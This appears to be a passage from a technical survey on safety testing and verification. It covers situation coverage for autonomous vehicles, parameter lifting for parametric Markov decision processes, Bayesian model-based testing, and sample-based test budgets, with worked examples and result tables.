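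Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the comparison to the CARLA simulator, where two cars meet at a T-junction. Their generator favoured the junction situations, road friction values and weather conditions it had used least. They planted faults by changing three settings of the car's detection system. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with smaller changes to the settings because they expected situation coverage to do better on faults that were harder to find. The table gives the settings in both studies and the number of crashes in 100 runs in the 2021 study.

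| Setting | Normal | 2021 fault | 2023 fault | Crashes, random (2021) | Crashes, situation coverage (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Confidence needed to detect a car | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 69 | 58 |
| Part of the image in which a car counts as a hazard | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 | 54 | 51 |
| Distance at which the car brakes | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 40 | 37 |

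Random generation produced more crashes than situation coverage with every fault in the 2021 study, and Proma and Alexander found no advantage for situation coverage with the smaller faults either. These results don't establish that random generation is better, because 100 runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. In the 2023 study, situation coverage produced fewer crashes with the braking-distance fault than with no fault.

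The choice of faults explains part of the result. Hawkins and Alexander selected faults that were easy to trigger, because about a third of their runs had an accident even without a planted fault. The later faults could affect almost any encounter with another car. Making the changes smaller weakened these faults but didn't confine them to a rare combination of conditions, though it may have made poor visibility more important.

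The implementation in the CARLA studies also had little room to improve on random generation, because it balanced each parameter separately and did not aim for combinations. If random generation selects each of the 12 junction situations with equal probability, 100 runs have a 99.8% chance of including them all. Combining the situations with six friction bins gives 72 pairs, of which 100 random runs would cover only about three-quarters on average. A pairwise generator could cover all 72, which would help if a fault appeared in only one pair.

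Counting crashes was also a poor way to compare the methods. If random generation already gives every value an equal chance, balancing the values only evens out the number of tests in each situation and doesn't change the expected number of crashes. Tahir and Alexander credit their method with more reliable failure rates for individual situations, which is a more plausible benefit than finding more crashes.

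The criterion itself may still be the problem. The three distances in the 2019 study are not directly related to manoeuvres such as overtaking, and coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs found a fault. None of the three studies was a demanding test of situation coverage on a mature system, but none supports the 2015 prediction that it would be a cost-effective way to find faults.

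### Choosing where to test

Recent work tries to reduce the parameter space before covering it. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (Grosse, Molin and colleagues, 2025) uses sensitivity analysis to estimate which parameters affect how dangerous a scenario is. In a highway case study, reducing the uncertainty from the parameters helped some of the three search methods tested find dangerous scenarios. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) similarly limits two-way or three-way coverage to influential factors.

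Leaving parameters out is risky because changing the truck's two penalties one at a time would make both look unimportant. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the choice of parameters affects simulation results and that different systems may need different parameters.

Coverage can also be measured by counting categories instead of parameter values. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) used more than 200,000 scenarios from German motorways to check whether each of 18 tags, such as a slower vehicle nearby, appeared in each of ten types of scenario. Every combination appeared at least ten times, but the ten types accounted for only about 75% of the recorded time. Adding a type for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise that share to 100% without any new data, so the figure depends heavily on how the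 categories are defined.

*Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole parameter space but allows larger gaps between tests where less danger is expected. In the scenario studied, another car cuts in front of the test car, and a grid holds 11,776 combinations of relative speed, distance and time taken to cut in. Each test counts as covering the grid points around it, in a neighbourhood that is small where conditions are common and dangerous and larger elsewhere. The method covered the grid with 482 tests, about one for every 24 points.

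They compared it with three other methods, using the same number of tests for each. Importance sampling concentrates tests where conditions are both likely and dangerous. Exhaustive testing found the line between crashing and not crashing. The boundary error is how far each method's estimate was from that line, with each parameter scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Grid coverage | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
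| Min and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.08 |
| Combinatorial testing | 86.5% | 0.14 |
| Random sampling | 84.3% | 0.19 |
| Importance sampling | 72.0% | 0.07 |

Importance sampling covered the least but located the boundary best, so higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better knowledge of where a system fails. The coverage comparison also favours the new method, which the researchers designed to fill the neighbourhoods they used for scoring. They estimated danger with a model of a human driver, so a system that fails where a human would be safe could fail inside one of the larger neighbourhoods.

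### Where tests lie and what parameters do

T-way coverage and dispersion measure where tests lie in a space, and a tester can calculate both without running the system. Parameter coverage measures whether changing a parameter changed the system's behaviour. Tahir and Alexander's tests were spread fairly evenly over six friction bins, but the car crashed about as often on slippery roads as on others, so the tests did not show that friction mattered.

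The planted faults in the same study come close to testing parameter coverage, because each one changes a decision parameter and keeps the same 100 situations. With situation coverage, raising the confidence threshold increased the number of crashes from 30 to 58, and narrowing the hazard area increased it to 51. Both increases are too large to be explained by chance, so the tests cover these two parameters when crashes are the metric. Shortening the braking distance increased the number only to 37, which could be chance, even though the situations were the same.

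## Dividing the parameter space of an MDP into safe and unsafe regions

Tests can miss failures that lie between the tested configurations, however closely those are spaced. If engineers have a parametric MDP of a system and its surroundings, they can use software to prove that every configuration in a region meets the requirement, or that every one violates it. Coverage is then the share of the parameter space for which there is such a proof. Junges and colleagues subtitled the 2024 journal version of their paper "covering the parameter space".

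High coverage in this sense doesn't mean the system is safe. Junges and colleagues analysed two versions of a model of how a computer system fails and classified essentially the whole parameter space of both. The requirement held everywhere in one version and nowhere in the other.

### Three problems

Junges and colleagues distinguish three problems:

1. **Verification.** Decide whether every configuration in a given region meets the requirement.
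2. **Exact synthesis.** Divide the whole parameter space into the configurations that meet the requirement and those that don't.
3. **Approximate synthesis.** Do the same with simple shapes such as rectangles, and stop once they cover a chosen percentage of the space.

If the answer to the first problem is no, at least one configuration in the region fails, but others may satisfy the requirement. To prove that they all fail, the software has to verify the opposite requirement. For the warehouse robot that always crosses the wet floor, neither proof can succeed on the range of slip probabilities from 0 to 0.10, because the violating region starts at 0.07.

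Exact synthesis needs a formula for the result in terms of the parameters. Junges and colleagues illustrate this with a method for simulating a die by flipping coins. With two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the method rolls a two with probability p(1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq). Fair coins give 1/6, while p = 0.4 and q = 0.7 give 0.1. If the probability of rolling a two must be at least 0.15, the curve where the formula equals 0.15 separates the safe configurations from the unsafe ones.

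Software can find such a formula by removing the model's states one at a time and joining the transitions into and out of each one. Removing a loop introduces division by one minus the loop's probability. For the warehouse robot's detour, this gives 0.76 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.95.

These formulas can become very long. The largest model that Junges and colleagues tried, a circuit with about 1.7 million states and two parameters, gave a formula with 10,260 terms. Only one of the 18 variants of the method finished within an hour. MDPs add another difficulty, because each policy has its own formula and the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

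Verifying a single region is also hard. In general, it is as hard as showing that a polynomial in several variables has no real root (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025, *Generalized Parameter Lifting*).

### Bounding a box of values

Parameter lifting works on a box, which gives each parameter a lowest and a highest value. It computes a bound on the worst result in the box, rather than its exact value, and does not need the formula.

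The exact worst case is hard to find when the same parameter value helps in one state and hurts in another. Parameter lifting lets each state choose its own worst value, even if the choices contradict each other:

1. In every state, replace each parameter with a choice between its lowest and highest values in the box.
2. Treat these choices as the actions of an ordinary MDP with no parameters.
3. Calculate the highest probability of failure that any policy for this new MDP can produce.

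The calculation allows different states to take different values from the box, whereas a configuration gives every state the same value. The highest probability of failure it finds is therefore an upper bound for every configuration in the box. If this bound satisfies the requirement, the whole box is safe. The lowest probability of failure is likewise a lower bound, and if it violates the requirement, the whole box is unsafe.

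Trying the two ends of each range is enough if the transition probabilities are expressions such as p, 1 − p or pq. Once each state has its own copy of a parameter, raising that copy can only move the final result in one direction, so the worst value is at one end of the range.

In an example from Heck and colleagues, a system reaches a bad state only if three steps happen in a row, with probabilities p, 1 − p and q. In the box, p ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and q from 0.6 to 0.7, and the probability of reaching the bad state must stay below 0.2. That probability is p(1 − p)q, which is at most 0.175 in this box, so every configuration in it is safe.

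Parameter lifting doesn't prove this at the first attempt. It uses p = 0.6 in the state with probability p and p = 0.3 in the state with probability 1 − p, which makes the latter probability 0.7. The bound is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294. This is above 0.2, but it doesn't show that any configuration fails, because p can't be 0.6 and 0.3 at once.

### Splitting undecided boxes

When the bounds don't show whether a box is safe or unsafe, the software splits it and checks each part. The parameter values used at different states can differ less in a smaller box, so the bounds are tighter. Heck and colleagues first split their box at p = 0.4. The last three rows of the table show one way to finish the proof.

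| Range of p | Calculation | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.60 | 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 | 0.294 | undecided |
| 0.30–0.40 | 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.70 | 0.196 | safe |
| 0.40–0.60 | 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.252 | undecided |
| 0.40–0.47 | 0.47 × 0.60 × 0.70 | 0.197 | safe |
| 0.47–0.53 | 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.70 | 0.197 | safe |
| 0.53–0.60 | 0.60 × 0.47 × 0.70 | 0.197 | safe |

Junges and colleagues save effort by first checking a few individual configurations in each box. If one is safe and another is unsafe, the box as a whole can't be proved safe or unsafe, so the software splits it immediately. If all of them are safe, or all are unsafe, the software tries to prove the same for the rest of the box.

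The software can split a box in several ways, such as cutting it into equal parts, or starting from a corner and growing the largest rectangle in which all the checked configurations agree. A proof for a larger rectangle classifies more of the space if it succeeds, but it is more likely to fail.

If the boundary is curved or diagonal, rectangles never fit it exactly, so some rectangles along it always contain both safe and unsafe configurations. These rectangles shrink as the splitting continues. The software can stop at any time and keep the proofs it has, which is why approximate synthesis aims to classify a set percentage of the parameter space.

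That percentage measures volume, and the undecided part may contain the parameter values that are most common in practice. Suppose the software analyzes slip probabilities from 0 to 0.50 and classifies all of them as safe or unsafe except those from 0.065 to 0.075, which covers 98% of the range. If most floors have a slip probability between 0.065 and 0.075, the region mass of the remaining 2% is more than half.

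### The best policy for each configuration and a fixed policy

The results for an MDP also depend on who chooses the policy, and when. Suppose a robot can take a short route, which succeeds with probability 1 − p, or a long route, which succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever p is. The value of p lies between 0 and 0.5, and its owner requires the robot to succeed with probability at least 0.75.

| p | Short route | Long route | Best choice |
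|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | short |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | short |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | either |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | long |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | long |

If the warehouse robot takes the best route for each value of p, its probability of success is always at least 0.8. Software that looks for a suitable policy at each value of p will therefore classify the whole range as safe. But if the robot always takes the short route, it misses the requirement whenever p is above 0.25, which is half the range.

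The first result means that for every p there is some policy that works, possibly a different one for each p. It doesn't guarantee that any single policy works for every p, so someone testing a deployed robot still needs to check whether the robot's particular policy does.

A designer who hasn't yet chosen a policy may want to know whether any single policy works for every p. Junges and colleagues call such a policy robust. Always taking the long route is robust here, but a robust policy doesn't always exist. Suppose the long route instead succeeds with probability 0.5 + p, perhaps because the conditions that make the short route dangerous also keep other traffic off the long one. The short route now meets the requirement up to p = 0.25 and the long route meets it from there on. One of the two works at every p, but neither works at all of them. (A robot that tossed a fair coin to choose would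 succeed with probability 0.75 at every p and so just meet the requirement, but someone would have to design it to do that.)

In this second example, the software can split the range at 0.25, prove the lower half safe using the short route and the upper half safe using the long one, and report 100% of the space as proven safe. Junges and colleagues warn that having a robust policy for each of two regions doesn't guarantee that a single policy is robust in both.

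Choosing the best route for each p is realistic if the robot can measure p before it sets off. A robot that can't measure p may still learn something about it from earlier trips. Junges and colleagues note that a robust policy sometimes needs memory, whereas the best policy for a known configuration doesn't. Being able to learn from earlier trips may be one reason for this.

To check a deployed policy, the tester should put it into the model before the analysis. The result is a Markov chain, a model with no choices left. Putting the policy into the model is easy when the policy is a table of actions and much harder when it is a neural network. Parameter lifting then bounds the results of that policy alone. For the short route, it proves that the range from 0 to 0.25 is safe and everything above it is unsafe.

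If the policy isn't fixed, the analysis becomes a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other chooses the parameter values in each state. Some actions represent events in the environment, such as the arrival of new files in a network protocol. In that case, the software lets both players work towards failure, so a proof of safety covers every possible policy, including the deployed one. In the first two-route example, this proof succeeds only up to p = 0.25, because one possible policy always takes the short route.

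### How far the methods scale

Junges and colleagues tested parameter lifting on five families of models and compared it with two methods that pass exact equations or formulas to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Each method had one hour per model. The table shows how much of the parameter space each approach classified as safe or unsafe, using the better of the two solver methods.

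| Model | States | Parameters | Parameter lifting | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit made of unreliable gates | 1,697,732 | 2 | 99% | 0% |
| File-transfer protocol | 40,721 | 2 | 87% | 0% |
| Ring of five computers passing tokens | 33 | 1 | 66% | 99% |
| Wireless network scheduler | 52 | 8 | 12% | 32% |

The number of parameters limited parameter lifting more than the number of states did. It classified 98% of the circuit's parameter space as safe or unsafe in 31 minutes, but made little progress on a scheduler with only 52 states. Halving the range of each of the scheduler's eight parameters produces 256 boxes, and halving them again produces 65,536. The largest scheduler in the same family has 52 parameters, so a single round of halving would produce about 4.5 quadrillion boxes. For such models, a tester may have to settle for random samples and a statistical guarantee.

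Parameter lifting did poorly on the ring of computers for a different reason. Every computer passes its token on with the same probability, but parameter lifting lets each state have its own value, which probably discards much of what makes the model predictable. It settled 64% of the space within milliseconds and only 2% more in the rest of the hour, while both solver methods settled 99% within 15 seconds.

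Trying both approaches can be useful even on a single model. In a ring of seven computers, parameter lifting could not settle the range from 0.28 to 0.35, but a solver settled it in 53 seconds. For the range from 0.80 to 0.90, parameter lifting found a proof in a hundredth of a second, while the solver methods timed out after two minutes.

### Recent progress

Heck and colleagues have since reduced the loss of precision caused by letting states use different values of the same parameter. Their method merges steps that depend on the same parameter before computing any bounds. In their example with probabilities p, 1 − p and q, the first two steps become one with probability p(1 − p). For p between 0.3 and 0.6, this product lies between 0.21 and 0.25, so the bound is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. This is the exact worst case, so the original box can be classified without splitting it.

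The older method couldn't use this merged step because p(1 − p) rises until p = 0.5 and then falls, so its highest value isn't at either end of the range. The new method calculates the lowest and highest values of each transition probability inside the box, wherever they occur. Heck and colleagues report that within seconds it analysed some models with up to 100 parameters that the older method couldn't solve. The gain depends on how many steps that share a parameter can be merged.

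The new method also covers boxes in which some transitions disappear. Suppose a robot finds its route blocked with probability b on each attempt and otherwise delivers its parcel. If it keeps trying, it eventually delivers with probability 1 for any b below 1, but with probability 0 when b is 1. The older method had to exclude b = 1. Because the new method handles such jumps, engineers can also use it to analyse a family of products in which some parameters switch features on or off and others vary continuously.

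*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends parameter lifting to properties with deadlines, such as the probability that a system fails within ten minutes. Its models combine choices, chance and events at random times. The method divides time into short steps, then lets a second player, called nature, choose the extreme parameter values. Both stages introduce errors, but the error from nature's choices shrinks with the size of the parameter boxes.

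### Using tests to narrow the range

A tester may not need a proof for every slip probability p from 0 to 0.5 if the true value is almost certainly below 0.2. Tests of the real system can show which part of the range is plausible. In the first two-route example, suppose the tester starts by considering every p from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that p exceeds 0.25 and the short route misses the requirement. The robot then takes the short route 40 times and fails five times. Bayes' rule weights each value of p by the probability of that result under it, which lowers the chance that p exceeds 0.25 to about 4%.

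*Uncertainty-aware Exploration in Model-based Testing* (Camilli, Gargantini and colleagues) automates this process for software with many uncertain probabilities. The tester writes an MDP of the system, marks the uncertain transitions and attaches a belief to each group of them. The testing tool chooses an action, runs the system, matches the output to a transition in the model and updates the belief.

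They express beliefs as Dirichlet distributions, whose parameters work like counts. In one example, an engineer has seen the three possible outcomes of an action 970, 20 and 10 times in 1,000 observations. The tool adds each new observation to the matching count and estimates each outcome's probability as its share of the total. An engineer who knows very little can start with a count of one half for every outcome.

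To choose tests, the tool first computes the policy most likely to reach each uncertain group of transitions. These policies often recommend different actions in the same state, and Camilli and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among them:

- **Flat**, the baseline from earlier work, gives each recommended action an equal chance.
- **History** favours groups that the tests have visited less often.
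- **Distance** favours groups with wider beliefs, measured by the smallest range that contains the true value with 95% probability. If one belief is 0.3 wide and another is 0.1 wide, it aims for the first group three times as often.
- **Frequency** favours groups that the system uses most often in practice.

They tried these strategies on three small systems with 9 to 12 states, with 2,000 tests per experiment and 100 repetitions of each. The distance strategy did best on all three, with an average error of 9% to 23%, compared with more than 50% for the flat strategy. To measure fault detection, they shifted the true probabilities by 0.02 to 0.08 and counted a fault as detected when the updated 95% range no longer included the original belief.

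| System | Faults detected, flat | Faults detected, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Home security system | 28% | 73% |
| Remote medical assistance | 39% | 56% |
| Online shop | 57% | 84% |

A fault in this experiment is a changed probability, which may be harmless. If the short route's failure probability rose from 0.10 to 0.15, the tool could detect the change, but the robot would still succeed with probability 0.85 and meet its requirement.

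Camilli and colleagues also generated nine artificial systems with 250 to 10,000 transitions. The flat strategy gave the least precise estimates in 85% of these experiments. The largest improvement came from a mixture of distance and frequency, which made the 95% ranges 2.65 times narrower on average when 20% of the transitions were uncertain. The flat strategy would need about seven times as many observations to match that, since such ranges shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations. When 80% of the transitions were uncertain, the same mixture made the ranges only 1.27 times narrower, presumably because almost any test then provides useful evidence. If the initial beliefs also varied in width, the flat strategy was more precise than the distance strategy on three of the nine systems.

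A tester who has already divided the parameter space into safe and unsafe regions could aim tests at beliefs that cross a boundary, but none of the strategies in the study does this. Suppose the limit on a route's failure probability is 0.25, and a tester believes that one route fails with a probability between 0.22 and 0.28 and another with a probability between 0.02 and 0.20. The distance strategy would concentrate on the second route because its range is wider, even though that route meets the requirement at every value in its range. Only the first route is in doubt, because its range includes the limit.

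### When the model is wrong

Classical verification algorithms often rely on a precise model (Badings, 2025), and parametric models only partly remove this need. The probabilities can vary, but the engineer must still list the right states and transitions. Camilli and colleagues assume that the tester knows all the states and actions, and which probabilities are uncertain.

The tool can detect some mistakes in the model, such as a missing outcome. For example, a model might allow a delivery to end only in success or a broken robot. If the robot returns intact with the parcel still on board, no transition matches the result, so the tool reports a conformance failure and ends the test. Changing the probabilities can't fix this, so the engineer has to add the missing outcome.

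Other mistakes produce no such warning. Suppose the short route fails with probability 0.1 when the robot's battery is fresh and 0.5 when it is low, but the model doesn't include the battery. Every trip still ends in one of the expected ways. If the tester charges the robot before each of 400 trips and sees 40 failures, they will estimate the failure probability at between about 0.07 and 0.13, well inside the safe region. But if half of the trips in normal use start with a low battery, the robot actually fails 30% of the time and misses its requirement. Further tests with a fresh battery would make the tester more confident in the wrong value. Comparing trips made under different conditions could reveal the problem, but only if the tester recorded the battery level.

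A proof can also be invalid if the engineer treats an uncertain probability as known. In the first two-route example, the long route's success rate is fixed at 0.8 in the model, so the tool would aim its tests at p and never revise the 0.8. If the true rate were 0.7, the tool would have proved the whole range of p safe, but neither route would meet the requirement in the half where p is above 0.25.

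## How many random configurations to test

When a model has too many parameters for exact region verification, a tester can draw configurations at random from a distribution and check each one against the requirement. If none fails, the violating region is probably small.

Suppose the violating region has a mass of at least 0.05. Each draw misses it with probability at most 0.95, so 90 independent draws all miss it with probability at most 0.95⁹⁰, which is just under 1%. If 90 configurations all pass, the tester can say with 99% confidence that the mass is below 0.05. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) has a formula that gives the same figure even if the tester waits for the results and then sets the limit at the worst value in the sample.

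The number of random configurations needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters or states, although each check takes longer in a larger model. Badings and colleagues took 9.5 minutes to test 5,000 configurations of a drone model with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states.

This method estimates how much of the distribution fails, but not where the failures are. A tester with several requirements may also want to know how many random tests are needed to find a violation of each. Chi and colleagues address both questions with a two-layer method. The first layer maps where each requirement is likely to fail, and the second uses the sizes of those regions to set the number of tests.

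### Mapping likely violations

The first layer uses the scenario approach, an optimisation technique that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. (A "scenario" in this sense is one sampled configuration and has nothing to do with driving tests.) Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, used it to approximate the long formulas that exact methods produce, and their tool handled more benchmarks than two leading exact tools. The steps are:

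1. Draw configurations at random and use a model checker to calculate the requirement's value, such as a probability of failure, at each one.
2. Fit a polynomial to these values, choosing the coefficients that make the largest error as small as possible. This largest error is the margin.
3. Mark every configuration where the polynomial comes within the margin of breaking the requirement. These configurations form the candidate region.

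In *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a cloud service that recovers requests by repairing them locally or moving them to a backup. The service admits a request with probability p, and a local repair succeeds with probability q. They fitted the polynomial −0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q to the highest recovery probability that either choice can achieve, with a margin of 0.082.

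Suppose the service must be able to recover requests with probability at least 0.40. The table shows three configurations with p = 0.7.

| q | True value | Polynomial | Polynomial minus margin | In candidate region | Violates requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.409 | 0.386 | 0.304 | yes | no |
| 0.4 | 0.397 | 0.456 | 0.374 | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.522 | 0.527 | 0.445 | no | no |

At q = 0.4, the polynomial's value is so high that the tester would miss the violation without subtracting the margin. Subtracting it also causes a false alarm at q = 0.2. For a requirement that sets an upper limit, such as a maximum probability of failure, the tester adds the margin instead.

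### How many samples the fit needs

A polynomial that fits the samples well could still be badly wrong elsewhere. The scenario approach limits how often this happens. With confidence 1 − η, configurations where the error exceeds the margin have a total mass of at most ε, provided that the number of samples is at least:

(2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + m + 1)

Here m is the number of terms in the polynomial, and the extra 1 is for the margin, which the fit must also determine. A polynomial with more terms can closely match more samples, so a close match is weaker evidence about the rest of the space.

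The table gives the number of samples for a polynomial of degree two with ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01.

| Parameters | Terms | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 345 |
| 2 | 6 | 465 |
| 10 | 66 | 2,865 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 206,265 |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | about 20 million |

At the speed of the drone study, 20 million checks would take almost four weeks, and the tester would also have to solve for half a million coefficients. A polynomial of degree one would need only about 40,000 samples for 1,000 parameters, but it usually fits less well. Chi, Liu and colleagues fitted polynomials to the cloud service's results under the policy of always repairing locally. Depending on the random sample, the margin was 0.090 or 0.098 at degree one and 0.034 or 0.038 at degree two.

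Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples because η appears inside a logarithm. With two parameters, reducing η from 0.01 to one in ten billion raises the number of samples from 465 to 1,202. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 instead raises it to 2,322.

If there is no model to check, simulation can estimate the value at each sampled configuration. Each configuration then needs repeated runs, so 465 configurations with 200 runs each would take 93,000 runs.

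### Collecting the regions

The second layer treats random testing as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random packets someone must buy to complete a set of coupons. Each candidate region is a coupon and each random configuration is a packet. Regions can overlap, so one configuration may yield several coupons.

If a region has mass q, one random configuration misses it with probability 1 − q, and k independent configurations all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of regions that no test has hit:

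(1 − q₁)ᵏ + (1 − q₂)ᵏ + … + (1 − q_M)ᵏ

Suppose three requirements have candidate regions with masses of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02.

| Tests | Chance of missing 0.30 | Chance of missing 0.10 | Chance of missing 0.02 | Expected number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 1.19 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 114 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

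To keep the expected number of missed regions at or below 0.1, the tester needs 114 tests, almost entirely because of the smallest region. If that region had a mass of 0.002 instead of 0.02, the tester would need 1,151 tests.

An expected number of 0.1 missed regions also means that the chance of missing at least one is at most 10%, because the number missed is a whole number. Chi and colleagues' separate formula for such probabilities gives a weaker bound of 25% in this example.

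The tester can also give each requirement a severity weight between 0 and 1 and multiply its term in the sum by that weight. If the smallest region belongs to a minor performance requirement with a weight of 0.2, the number of tests falls from 114 to 42, which leaves a 43% chance of missing that region.

Overlap between regions changes how long it takes to find them all, but not this budget. If two regions have a mass of 0.10 each, it takes 15 tests on average to hit both when they are separate and 10 when they coincide. The expected number missed after k tests is 2 × 0.9ᵏ in either case, because overlap makes the tester more likely to miss both regions and less likely to miss just one. The tester therefore needs to know only the mass of each region, whereas calculating the exact average time to find them all requires the combined mass of every possible group of regions.

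### Tests on ten families of models

Chi and colleagues tried the method on ten families of models, most of them network protocols and distributed algorithms, with 28 requirements in total. They assumed all configurations within the chosen ranges were equally likely. For each requirement, they fitted a polynomial of degree two with ε = 0.2, which took between 111 and 181 samples. Those numbers correspond to models with one to three parameters under the formula above.

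The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the fitted regions. Chi and colleagues found that the plain fit could overfit, producing large coefficients and poor predictions at other configurations, so they regularised it by adding a small penalty for large coefficients. They also solved the regularised fit numerically rather than exactly. They therefore made no claim based on the sample bound and drew 256 new configurations to measure how well each region worked.

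For 27 of the 28 requirements, none of the 256 configurations both violated the requirement and fell outside the candidate region, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the mass of such violations. The other requirement, for a wireless network, had one such violation and an upper bound of 4.1%. These bounds account for the number of quantities that Chi and colleagues estimated at once.

They then ran ten random tests on each model, repeated this 64 times and counted the requirements without a confirmed violation. The certified bound in the table is an upper limit on the expected count, calculated from the 256 earlier configurations. The budget is the number of tests needed to lower that limit to 0.1.

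| Model | States | Requirements | Certified bound | Observed average | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File retransmission | 2,691 | 2 | 0.077 | 0.016 | 10 |
| Consensus | 272 | 3 | 0.064 | 0 | 9 |
| Anonymous messaging | 1,145 | 2 | 0.078 | 0 | 10 |
| Contract signing | 23,863 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.016 | 9 |
| FireWire | 4,093 | 4 | 0.101 | 0.047 | 11 |
| Self-stabilising ring | 9 | 2 | 0.073 | 0 | 10 |
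| Leader election | 26 | 2 | 0.081 | 0 | 10 |
| Redundant logic gates | 78,332 | 2 | 0.085 | 0 | 10 |
| Wireless network | 3,126 | 4 | 0.204 | 0.062 | 13 |
| Network address setup | 1,495 | 5 | 0.189 | 0.094 | 13 |

Every observed average was below its certified bound. Even the highest, 0.094, amounts to only six missed requirements over 64 repetitions.

These regions were easy to find, though. Between 34% and 45% of the 256 configurations violated each requirement, and ten tests miss a region with a mass of 0.34 less than 2% of the time. No experiment involved a region as small as 0.02, where the number of tests starts to matter.

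The 256 configurations had also revealed at least 88 violations of each requirement before the random tests began. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who wants only one example of each violation can search the candidate regions directly instead of testing at random. A budget is more useful when the tester has already chosen random testing, perhaps because each test involves real equipment and the number of tests must be fixed in advance.

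### Costs and competing budgets

The whole procedure took between 0.8 and 106.5 seconds per model. Checking the 256 configurations was the slowest stage for eight of the ten models, because Chi and colleagues used exact arithmetic. Within a 30-minute limit, they could analyse versions of the logic-gate model with up to 3.4 million states, but versions of the self-stabilising ring with only up to 129 states.

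The polynomial saves time during testing because the tester needs an exact check only when a configuration falls in a candidate region. Chi and colleagues report 131 to 320 exact checks per model in this stage, compared with 1,280 to 3,200 if they had checked every requirement in every test. Part of the saving seems to come from no longer checking a requirement after confirming one violation, since their counts are about what one would expect if they did this. For the anonymous messaging model, stopping in this way would reduce the number of checks from 1,280 to about 335 without any polynomial. The polynomial reduces it further, to 131, but fitting the polynomials took 362 checks in faster, approximate arithmetic.

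Chi and colleagues also compared their budgets with those from a simpler rule that gives each requirement an equal share of the 0.1 target. Their rule needed one test fewer in four of the families and the same number in the other six. In a calculation with 16 invented regions, whose masses ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, it needed 36 tests instead of 46 to reach a target of 0.01. The saving comes from differences in mass, because regions with large masses use up almost none of the target and leave more for those with small masses. If all the regions have the same mass, the two rules give the same budget.

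The evidence for the regularised fit is also mixed. In a separate comparison on 20 requirements, it had a smaller average error than the plain fit on every requirement and took 1,075 seconds instead of 1,804. But its candidate regions were looser, with an average mass of 0.540, compared with 0.469 for the plain fit's regions and 0.409 for the true violating regions. Neither fit missed any violations among the 200 configurations used for the comparison.

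### Violations outside the candidate region

The theoretical guarantee still allows violations with a total mass of up to ε outside the candidate region, so a violating region smaller than ε could lie entirely outside it.

The candidate region can miss a violating region entirely only if none of the samples used for the fit landed in the violating region. At each sampled configuration, the polynomial is within the margin of the true value, so any violation in the sample is also in the candidate region. With 465 samples, a violating region with a probability mass of 0.02 has less than one chance in 10,000 of containing no sample, but one with a mass of 0.002 has a 39% chance.

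Chi and colleagues offer a composition theorem meant to account for both omitted violations and too few tests. Under the theorem, the expected number of undiscovered requirements is at most the sum of the (1 − q)ᵏ terms plus the sum of the ε values. But they define an undiscovered requirement as one whose candidate region no test has hit, so the expected number is exactly the first sum, and the inequality would hold without the ε terms.

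The ε term for a requirement bounds the probability that a single random configuration is one of the requirement's omitted violations. It doesn't bound the probability that a whole series of tests fails to find a violation, although the theorem's proof treats it as if it did.

For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and a requirement's violating region has a mass of 0.002. The candidate region has a mass of 0.30 but consists entirely of false alarms. For ten tests, the theorem's formula gives 0.7¹⁰ + 0.05, or about 0.08. The probability that none of the ten tests lands in the violating region is 0.998¹⁰, or about 0.98.

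A candidate region can also be empty. Its term in the sum is then 1 however many tests the tester runs, so the expected number missed cannot fall to 0.1. The tester has to leave that region's requirement out of the budget, even though it may have a small violating region that the fit did not detect.

Exact confirmation solves the problem of false alarms because the tester runs the model checker on each configuration that falls in a candidate region and counts only real violations. To set the budget, the tester replaces q with a lower bound on the mass of real violations inside the candidate region, estimated from independent samples. The budget is then valid even if the polynomial fits poorly. Chi and colleagues used this version in their experiments, so the lack of a guarantee for the fit doesn't invalidate the budgets in the table.

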